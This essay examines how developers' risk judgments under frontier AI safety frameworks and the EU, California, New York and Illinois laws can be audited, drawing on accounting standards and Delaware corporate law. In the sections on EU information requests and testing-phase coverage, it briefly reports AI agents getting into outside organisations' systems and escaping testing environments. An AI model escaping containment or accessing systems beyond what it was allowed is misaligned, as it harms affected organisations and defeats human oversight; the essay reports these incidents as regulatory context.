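# How judgment calls under principles-based AI regulation get audited after the fact

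## What is left to a developer's judgment, and what it means to audit it

Principles-based regulation sets an aim and leaves the people it covers to work out how to meet it. "Drive at a speed that suits the conditions" is a principles-based rule. "Do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour" is a bright-line rule, and a camera can establish a breach without anyone exercising judgment. Most bodies of law mix the two. The principles-based rule is harder for a court to apply because it must decide, usually after a crash, whether a speed such as 45 was too fast for an icy road.

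Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems, tend to set principles rather than specific rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build these systems, counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. A developer (a company that trains and releases such a model) mostly decides for itself how dangerous the model is and whether its precautions are good enough. A reviewer is anyone who assesses that decision afterwards, whether an outside auditor or a regulator with legal powers. It is hard for a reviewer to tell a sound decision from a poor one when the developer broke no rule set in advance.

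Developers explain how they intend to make these decisions in a safety framework, a published document on how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dates from September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from December 2023. Both began as voluntary, but such frameworks have since served as a foundation for AI rules in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

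The core of a framework is its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires stated safeguards. Anthropic's lower biological threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of known types. Its higher one is the ability to replace the scarce specialists a team would need to develop a new type. OpenAI has a High and a Critical level for each danger it tracks. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. None of these definitions contains a number. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research does contain one, a doubling of the rate of AI progress, but a doubling counts even if the company only expects it.

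Mitigation adequacy, meaning whether safeguards reduce a risk to an acceptable level, is vaguer still. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic misuse will not become significantly more likely. OpenAI requires that risks be "sufficiently minimized". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that nobody could tell from OpenAI's wording what level of assurance would suffice. Anthropic more or less concedes the point about its own approach, warning that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

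The frameworks do contain some bright-line rules. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months and promises to show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. A reviewer could check both from the reports' dates and distribution lists. Other deadlines depend on the company's judgment. Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination.

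### The judgments inside a release decision

Before a release, the developer has to decide which dangers to test for, whether the tests drew out everything the model can do, whether the results cross a threshold, whether the safeguards suffice, and how much of the remaining risk to accept. Each is a risk judgment, meaning a decision made under uncertainty, and a mistake in an early one can affect the later ones without being noticed.

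Developers decide which dangers to test for. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, which it says suits the strengths of current models and is easier to assess. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, gives biological tests priority over chemical ones because the potential harm is greater, and uses the biological results as indicators for both. Either choice may well be right, but the results cannot show a danger that only an omitted test would have found.

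Whether a test drew out the model's full ability is what specialists call elicitation. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more. Refusals muddy the picture too, because a model that declines to answer a dangerous question looks the same in the raw score as one that does not know the answer. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent against an indicative threshold of 80. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90. The same model, on the same questions, fell on either side of the line depending on a scoring rule. (OpenAI published both figures and relied on the higher.)

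Even when test scores are sound, a developer has to judge what they mean. OpenAI ran four biology tests for its High level, and Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three, two of which may have become too easy to separate current models. The company treated the model as High as a precaution. It ran four more tests for the Critical level, and Astra crossed none of those thresholds. For three of the four, OpenAI wrote that setting a threshold was difficult and that it had drawn on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so those thresholds were themselves recent judgments.

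Sometimes the available tests can no longer measure a model's abilities. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily automate the work of entry-level researchers. Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of the relevant tests to measure, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the claim rested primarily on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

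Developers also judge whether doubt about a model's safety is enough reason to tighten controls. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it tightened its controls on that basis. It did not conclude that the model met the threshold until September 1. Anthropic had similarly added protections for Claude Opus 4 when it could no longer confidently rule out dangerous help with weapons. In both cases, a developer that waited for proof could have read the same evidence and not yet changed its controls.

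After a model crosses a threshold, the developer still has to judge whether to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes both that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Part of the evidence for the safeguards was that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI also added further layers of monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Calling these safeguards sufficient is a judgment that goes beyond the measured refusal rate, and the announcement does not state what rate would have been too low.

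The remaining judgment is as much about values as facts. Anthropic must explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risk left after safeguards, and two people who agree on every probability could still disagree about whether to go ahead. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to a danger other developers have already created, the report needs approval from its board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in addition to the usual approval from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. A reviewer can at least check that whoever accepted the risk had the authority to do so and knew how large it was.

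### An invented example

A hypothetical developer uses a biology test scored out of 100, and its framework sets the threshold at 70. A new model scores 62. The developer shows the results to five outside experts. Three find the score fair, and two think the test understates what the model can do. The developer concludes that the model is below the threshold, adds filters that block dangerous biology questions, and releases it.

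After the release, a year could pass without incident, or someone could get around the filters and seriously misuse the model. In both cases, the score, the dissent, the filters and everything else the developer could have known are the same up to the day of release.

Nobody broke a bright-line rule, since 62 is below the threshold of 70. A reviewer still has to ask where that threshold came from, whether 62 was a fair measure of the model, how much weight the two dissenters out of five deserved, and how good the filters were.

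Real cases are similar but more complicated. Astra scored 0.528 against a preliminary threshold of 0.600 on one of OpenAI's Critical-level tests, a test of predicting how well variants of a virus shell will package. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had passed the company's lower biological threshold but not the higher one, and released Fable 5.1 to the general public.

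### How accountants audit a figure that nobody can observe

Financial auditors have long dealt with a version of this problem. A bank closing its books on December 31 has to state how much of its lending it will never get back. That figure is an accounting estimate, which generally involves subjective assumptions and uncertain measurement. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of public companies in the United States, sets the rules for checking such estimates in *AS 2501*. The auditor may test the company's process, develop an independent expectation of the figure, look at later events, or combine these approaches.

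To test the process, the auditor examines the methods, the data and the significant assumptions. An assumption is significant if, for example, a small change in it would change the estimate a lot, or if it is open to manipulation or bias. Where an assumption depends on what the company intends to do, the auditor looks at the company's written plans, its ability to carry them out and whether it has done what it said in the past. In the invented example, the reviewer would ask how the developer ran the test and arrived at 70, what the two dissenting experts wrote, who read it, and whether the developer has kept its filters running in the past.

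To develop an independent expectation, the auditor uses some or all of their own methods, data and assumptions to produce a figure, then compares it with the company's. This gives the auditor a starting point other than management's estimate. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, a guide to the standard, warns that auditors may anchor on that estimate and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. Similarly, a reviewer who starts from a developer's figure of 62 will tend to ask whether 62 is defensible, when testing the model afresh might have produced 71.

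Independence is a matter of degree, though. An auditor who borrows the company's data or assumptions has to test them first. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review based only on public evidence, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of the higher biological threshold. But it objected that the judgment relied on what may have been fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected poor elicitation in one test, estimating that the human participants had received two to ten times the resources given to the model. The review is a useful second opinion, but most of its numbers came from Anthropic.

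Later events count only to the extent that they reflect conditions on the date of the estimate. A borrower who goes bankrupt in January was probably already in trouble in December, but one whose factory burned down in January may have been healthy until then. Likewise, the misuse in the invented example is evidence about the safeguards at release if it relied on a trick that already worked that day, and much weaker evidence if it depended on a tool that appeared ten months later. The quiet year is also ambiguous, because perhaps nobody tried to get around the safeguards.

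Three of the four main views on auditing AI developers correspond to these approaches. Advocates of process review would assess the information the developer gathered, its reasoning, the sign-off and the record. Others would have qualified peers make the judgment again, which corresponds to the independent expectation. A third group would score developers' predictions against what happened, extending the test of later events from one estimate to a long run of them. Supporters of the fourth view favour fixed standards or approval in advance, which would reduce the judgment that needs review. If the law prescribed the test, the time allowed and the pass mark, a reviewer would have far less to check.

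The correspondence is inexact in places. The PCAOB's process test also requires the auditor to evaluate whether the assumptions were reasonable, which makes it partly a substantive review, meaning one that assesses whether the decision itself was reasonable given the information available at the time. Anthropic's policy limits its yearly outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

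A bigger difference is that the developer's figure is compared with a threshold. If an auditor's evidence supports a range of reasonable estimates, the auditor accepts a figure inside the range and treats one outside it as misstated by its distance from the nearest reasonable value. Suppose a reviewer of the invented model concludes that its true score is between 60 and 74. The reviewer would accept the developer's 62, but the threshold of 70 is also inside the range, so the reviewer still wouldn't know whether the model was over it. Accountants can accept a range because a small error in an estimate usually makes a small error in the accounts, whereas a few points near a threshold can change the decision.

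### Three verdicts that people run together

After a release goes wrong, critics tend to say that the developer "failed". They may mean that it broke its own procedure, that its decision was unreasonable at the time, or only that the decision turned out badly. Any of these can be true while the other two are false.

Suppose the developer's framework requires a written memo of expert dissent to reach the chief executive before sign-off. The chief executive discusses both objections with the experts at length and has the test rerun with more time. The score barely changes, and the chief executive signs. The memo arrives the next morning. The developer has broken its procedure, but the decision was reasonable and nothing bad came of it over the following year.

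In a different version of the case, the memo arrives on time with every signature in place. According to the memo, the model ran out of time on a third of the questions, and a rerun would take two days. The chief executive reads it, declines the rerun because a competitor is about to launch, and releases the model. Nobody happens to misuse it. This was a poor decision, even though the paperwork was in order and the outcome was fine.

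The developer could instead do everything well. It follows its procedure, reruns the test, gets 63, and pays outsiders to attack the filters, and the attacks fail. Four months later somebody gets past the filters in a way no one had thought of, and serious misuse follows. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warned lawmakers to expect such cases, since even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. The developer's decision was reasonable, but people who know the outcome tend to judge the decision by it, which psychologists call outcome bias.

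Real incidents are seldom sorted this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covered an eleven-month lapse that the company had disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The lapse shows that a safeguard was not running where it should have been, but it does not establish whether anyone acted unreasonably or whether harm resulted. Whether anyone acted unreasonably depends on how the gap arose and who knew about it, and it may not have involved a decision at all.

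The distinction also affects what each kind of review can catch. A purely procedural audit would flag the late memo but pass the refused rerun. A regulator that opens files only after an incident would investigate the developer that had one despite doing everything well, and would never learn of the developer that avoided one by luck.

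## What AI laws now let auditors and regulators examine

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes developers of the most advanced models write down how they handle catastrophic risk. All four laws leave the capability thresholds and the choice of safeguards largely to the developer. They differ on who may examine those choices, and whether the examiner must judge them or only check that the developer followed its own document.

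### The European Union's duties and powers

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the most latitude. Its Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test such a model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks, including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence. The Act gives no figure for how far a developer must reduce any of them.

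A voluntary Code of Practice supplies the method, though a developer that doesn't sign it has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Under the Code's Commitment 4, a signatory sets acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, usually tiers of measurable capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory then adds a safety margin for uncertainty and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory must not continue developing, selling or using the model as planned.

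Under the Code, the invented developer with a threshold of 70 and a score of 62 would have to explain why the tier begins at 70 and how large a margin it keeps below that. The developer chooses the margin, and a score of 62 is outside a five-point margin but inside a ten-point one. The Code helps a reviewer by replacing one unexplained judgment with two or three explained ones, but it doesn't settle any of them.

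The explanation goes into a Model Report, which the signatory sends to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the developer decided to proceed, including whether outsiders had input. None of the American laws requires as full a record of the reasoning. The Code generally requires the report by the time of release, so its first version cannot be influenced by later events.

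The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone over them until August 2, 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission can now request documents and information. If those are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk directly, it can evaluate the model and bring in independent experts to help. It can also require a developer to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

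The Commission can fine a developer only for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. Intent or negligence is easy enough to establish when a document is missing. To find negligence in inadequate mitigation, the Commission would have to say what proper care looked like at the time and show that the developer took less care than that. As of early December 2026, no such substantive review had publicly led to a fine.

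The European Commission describes three sources of help for the regulator: a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser for model testing, and a confidential tool through which people who work with a developer can report possible violations. The reporting tool may matter most for judgment calls, since an employee can report that a written justification left out the real argument, which a Model Report alone would not reveal.

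### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's questions to AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers secure their models and buildings to prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Separately,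 more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data.

In October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Less is known about who received the safety questions. Virkkunen named no companies, but told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received them and others had not, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with those others. In mid-October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews connected the requests to incidents over the summer in which the two companies' agents had got into outside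 organisations' systems. The Commission has not announced a finding against either company.

The subjects made public mostly concern practices that an official can check, such as whether outside evaluators had access. None is a direct question about where a developer sets its thresholds or why it accepts a given risk. The question about outside recommendations comes closest to a risk judgment. An official who put it to the invented developer would be asking about the two experts out of five who thought the test understated the model's abilities, and what the company did about their objections.

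A company has a legal duty to answer the Commission's requests. If it ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second, and can fine the company if it ignores that one too. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, who called the requests about training data a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. The article also reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an earlier escape from testing, in May. A missing report is a much easier case for a regulator than a poor judgment, and I expect early enforcement anywhere to start with cases like it.

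### Whether the Act covers a model before release

The summer's incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". A Commission official replied anonymously that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports both remarks.

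A month earlier, the Commission had described the duty more broadly. It told Soares that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. On that reading, the AI Office could ask to see a risk assessment from the middle of training even if nothing had gone wrong, whereas on the official's account it would have to wait until the model escaped.

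Part of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. Pistillo (2025) separates them in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. The first is whether a developer has duties before release for a model the Act will cover anyway. On this question the text supports the Commission's position, because both the Act and the Code refer to risks during development. The second is whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company, which Pistillo treats as open.

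The case that the Act covers models that a company keeps to itself starts from the phrase "putting into service", which the Act defines to include supplying an AI system for the developer's own use in the Union. But that phrase applies to AI systems, while for general-purpose models the Act refers only to "placing on the market", and the company can argue that it hasn't placed its model on the market. The Act also exempts models and systems built and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development that come before a product reaches the market.

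Pistillo reconciles these provisions by drawing the line at internal deployment. The Act would not cover testing before staff start using a model, but it would cover use inside the company unless scientific research was the model's only purpose. This reading seems sensible, though no court has adopted it and it leaves a hard case unresolved. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in OpenAI's incident. The AI Office's power to demand the records could depend on whether that model was in testing, in use or devoted to research.

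Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, raised a related problem with Soares. Under the EU's separate product liability rules, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asked whether it is enough for an AI company to say it did not want something to happen, or whether regulators should assess what the company did to prevent it. Only the second approach requires examining the company's judgment.

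### Keeping to one's own framework in three American states

American state laws avoid much of this dispute by explicitly naming internal use. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same requirement and also makes large developers describe how they review safeguards before using a model "extensively internally". New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to California's law.

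Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as similar enough to form a national standard in practice. They apply in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

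| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
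| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The central duty is nearly identical in each state. A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The Illinois act lists ten subjects on which the developer must describe its approach, including how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews their adequacy when deciding to release a model. The act sets no minimum standard for the approach itself.

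This makes it easier to penalize a developer for breaking a promise than for making a weak one. Suppose one developer promises to rerun every biology test with double the time, and skips a rerun once. Another promises only to "consider appropriate testing" and runs each test once, in a hurry. The first has failed to comply with its framework and can face a penalty. The second has probably complied with its own, even if its decisions are worse. This gives a company's lawyers an obvious reason to advise it to promise less.

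Developers face some pressure not to weaken their frameworks, because the frameworks are public and customers, journalists and rival companies can compare them. In Illinois, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it difficult to weaken a framework unnoticed. But the act has no test for whether the justification is good.

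The state penalties are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in annual turnover can be fined up to $300 million in the EU, but no more than $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. In each state, only the attorney general can bring the case.

Even the deadlines involve some judgment. The 72 hours in Illinois begin once the developer has learned enough to form a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. To check whether a report was on time, a reviewer first has to decide when a reasonable person would have formed that belief.

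### What developers may not say about risk

The state laws come closest to reviewing judgment where they prohibit false or misleading statements. Illinois bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. California's act contains the same prohibitions in almost the same words, and New York's amended act follows them.

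All three make an exception for a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Good faith means the speaker honestly believed the statement, and reasonableness means the speaker had adequate grounds for believing it. The exception requires both, so an honest but careless statement gets no protection.

Suppose the chief executive in the earlier example reads the memo about the model running out of time, declines the rerun, then announces that the model is below the dangerous level and sincerely believes it. A court would still have to decide whether the announcement was misleading and, if so, whether it was reasonable given the memo. That would require examining the evidence available at the time, which is most of what a substantive review involves.

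A statement of opinion is harder to challenge than a statement of fact. "We judge the remaining risk to be acceptable" is literally false only if the company did not believe it. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about how it was formed that a reasonable reader would expect. Courts have not yet had to decide whether to read the AI laws the same way. If they do, omitting that two of five experts dissented might make the company's statement misleading.

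Large developers can't avoid scrutiny entirely by staying silent, because they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators before releasing a new model. But they can keep those summaries short and cautious, and a vague statement gives an attorney general less to check.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can apply a similar rule without an AI-specific law. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. This requirement suits risk judgments well because it concerns the evidence a company had when it made the claim. A developer that advertised its filters as effective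 without testing them would still have lacked that basis even if nothing went wrong in the following year, and a later failure would not by itself make the claim deceptive if the developer had tested them properly.

Bot Mutiny lists news reports that the FTC confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies at the end of September 2026 and demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October.

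Deception law depends on what a company tells its customers, so a developer that took a reckless risk and made no claims about it would have deceived nobody. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The agency has used this power against companies with poor data security, but applying it to the release of an AI model would be a much larger step. In either kind of case, a first violation usually leads to an order to change conduct, with civil penalties if the company breaks the order.

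### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require an independent audit of frontier developers. Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later.

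The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read the material on site and restricting notes. Such rules are understandable for documents about biological weapons, but they could make it harder for an auditor to reconstruct a complicated decision from several hundred pages.

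To keep the audit independent, the act bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have a long-established body of standards under that name, but the act does not identify an equivalent for AI safety, so the first auditors may have to work out much of the method themselves.

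The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", a phrase the act does not define. It must describe and explain any material deviations, including the rationale for each, and recommend improvements to the developer's compliance processes. It must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has appointed senior people to implement the rules and given them enough power to do so.

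The enacted text limits the audit to compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which is narrower than the audit of compliance with the act's obligations that Levi and colleagues describe. That section covers the framework, the published risk summaries, the reports on internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them.

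The framework must describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards, and the auditor checks that the developer followed that description. No provision requires the auditor to decide whether the safeguards were adequate. In the invented example, the auditor would confirm that the threshold was 70, the score was 62, the experts were consulted as promised and somebody with authority signed the release.

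The developer's own wording determines how much further the auditor has to go, so the same release could receive a light review or a thorough one. If the developer promises in its framework that "the chief executive will determine whether safeguards are adequate", a signed determination is enough. If it promises that "we will release a model only when safeguards reduce the risk to a low level", the auditor can hardly confirm compliance without asking whether the risk was low.

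The ban on misleading statements gives auditors another way to examine a developer's safeguards. Because the ban is part of the section under audit, an auditor would arguably have to consider whether the developer's public claims about its safeguards were misleading and, if so, whether they were reasonable when made. Doing this thoroughly would come close to judging whether the safeguards are adequate. An auditor could instead check only that the developer has a document to back each published claim. The text would support either approach, at least until the attorney general or a court gives a view.

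The requirement to explain deviations is useful but applies only to departures from the rules. If the framework included no commitment to a rerun, refusing one is not a deviation, and the auditor need not record why the chief executive refused. The report could therefore omit the worst judgment in that example.

Regulators may also see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state emergency agency. Both can ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions there too, for reasons such as trade secrets and cybersecurity. The act gives them no clear right to an unredacted copy, though legislators evidently thought regulators might sometimes hold one, since another provision exempts such copies from public records requests.

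An unfavourable audit does not itself bring a penalty. The attorney general would have to show an underlying violation, such as a false statement or a failure to follow the framework. The audit would help find one, and the developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

California legislators have also proposed rules for the reviewers. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits, and given the public a way to report auditor misconduct. SB 813, as introduced the same year, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, and given certified developers a defence in injury lawsuits. The certifying body, rather than the developer, would have judged whether the safeguards were acceptable. Legislators often rewrite bills before passing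 them, so these first versions show what the sponsors wanted, not necessarily what became law.

### Judgments that nobody has to check

The EU's AI Office may examine almost any part of a covered developer's risk judgment, but it isn't required to do so for each model or on any timetable. The Illinois auditor must conduct reviews on a set timetable, but they mostly cover adherence. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's amended act requires an outsider to review a release decision unless the attorney general decides to investigate.

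Measurements of a model's abilities get the most outside scrutiny. The EU Code generally requires signatories to have independent evaluators test a model, except when it is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. An outside tester might find that a model given a score of 62 should have scored 71, above a threshold of 70, but does not have to assess whether 70 was the right threshold.

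None of these four laws requires an outside reviewer to routinely judge whether a developer chose the right dangers to test for, set its thresholds in the right place or made its safeguards strong enough. Nor must a reviewer routinely judge whether doubt about a model was reason enough to tighten controls, or whether the benefits of a release justified the remaining risk. An auditor can comply fully with the Illinois act and leave all these questions to the developer.

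## The case for reviewing how the decision was made

Supporters of process review think an outsider can learn a lot about the judgments these laws leave to developers without making those judgments again. For example, a developer that ignored something it could easily have found out decided carelessly, even if it reached the right answer.

One argument for reviewing the process is that an auditor usually understands a model less well than the developer's staff, who have watched it through months of training and testing. An auditor who arrives a year later and overrules the staff could easily replace a better judgment with a worse one. Checking how the staff made the decision, including whether anyone read a memo from dissenting experts, takes much less expertise.

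In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper mostly about which companies a law should cover, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also argue that the rules should often address a developer's procedures and activities rather than focus narrowly on the properties of its models. Researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and rules tied to a model's features become outdated quickly. For example, OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding in 2024, yet almost certainly used too little computing power to fall under a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. A duty to test carefully and keep a record would not have depended on the model's size.

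Outcomes also depend on luck. Two developers that release equally risky models after equally careless testing have behaved equally badly, even if only one has an incident. Judging them by outcomes would deter carelessness only weakly, because most careless releases would go unpunished.

A developer can also be fairly sure before a review that it has met a duty of process, because it can check whether it reran a doubtful test and answered the objections. It cannot be sure that a reviewer will later agree that its safeguards were adequate. Unlike a bright-line rule, a duty of process leaves the developer free to choose its own tests.

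### How Delaware courts treat a bad bet

Company law has long worked this way, most famously in Delaware, where most of America's largest companies are incorporated. Under its business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues over a bad decision has to rebut that presumption, for instance by showing that the directors had a personal stake or were grossly negligent in gathering information. If the shareholder succeeds, the directors generally have to prove that the transaction was fair. Otherwise the court leaves the decision alone, unless it was so irrational that no sensible person could have thought it worthwhile.

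In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, lost that protection. They had approved the sale of the company at $55 a share after a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. They had no valuation study, and none had read the merger agreement. The price was almost 50 percent above the market price, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that the premium did not show the directors knew what the company was worth. It found them grossly negligent, and the case settled for $23.5 million.

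In the *Citigroup* case of 2009, shareholders sued the bank's directors after it lost billions of dollars on investments linked to risky mortgages. They argued that the board had ignored warning signs, most of which were public evidence that the housing market was getting worse. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the claims about mortgage losses at an early stage, because misjudging a business risk is not the same as acting in bad faith. Trans Union's shareholders had won even though they received a large premium, and Citigroup's mostly lost in court despite their heavy losses, so the judges can't have been grading outcomes.

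*Van Gorkom* alarmed directors, and in 1986 Delaware let companies adopt charter clauses that free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. Most large companies adopted one, so the standard still applies but directors who fall short of it seldom pay. A process duty for AI developers would need its own penalty.

Deference to AI companies would also need a better justification than Delaware's. Its judges leave directors alone partly because shareholders chose to invest, share the profits from risky decisions and can spread their money over many companies, none of which would apply to the victims of a biological attack. Delaware's test for conflicts of interest also fits poorly, because it covers only directors who gain something that shareholders do not. An AI company's executives and shareholders may both gain from an early release while much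 of the danger falls on the public, and this would not count as a conflict under the test. A regulator could sensibly adopt the rule's conditions without granting the near-immunity that directors get for meeting them.

### When nobody made a decision

The business judgment rule protects decisions, so it does little for directors who never considered a problem. Delaware has a separate duty of oversight for them, which comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health care company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors for referring patients. The court reasoned that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings them the information they need. Under a later case, *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors can fail in this duty by having no such system or by having one and consciously ignoring it.

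For years shareholders almost never won these cases. Then, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one go ahead against Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject, and no procedure requiring managers to pass on warnings. Managers had received several alarming reports, but the board's minutes did not mention them. Blue Bell pointed out that it followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The court answered that this did not mean the board itself was monitoring the company's most important risk.

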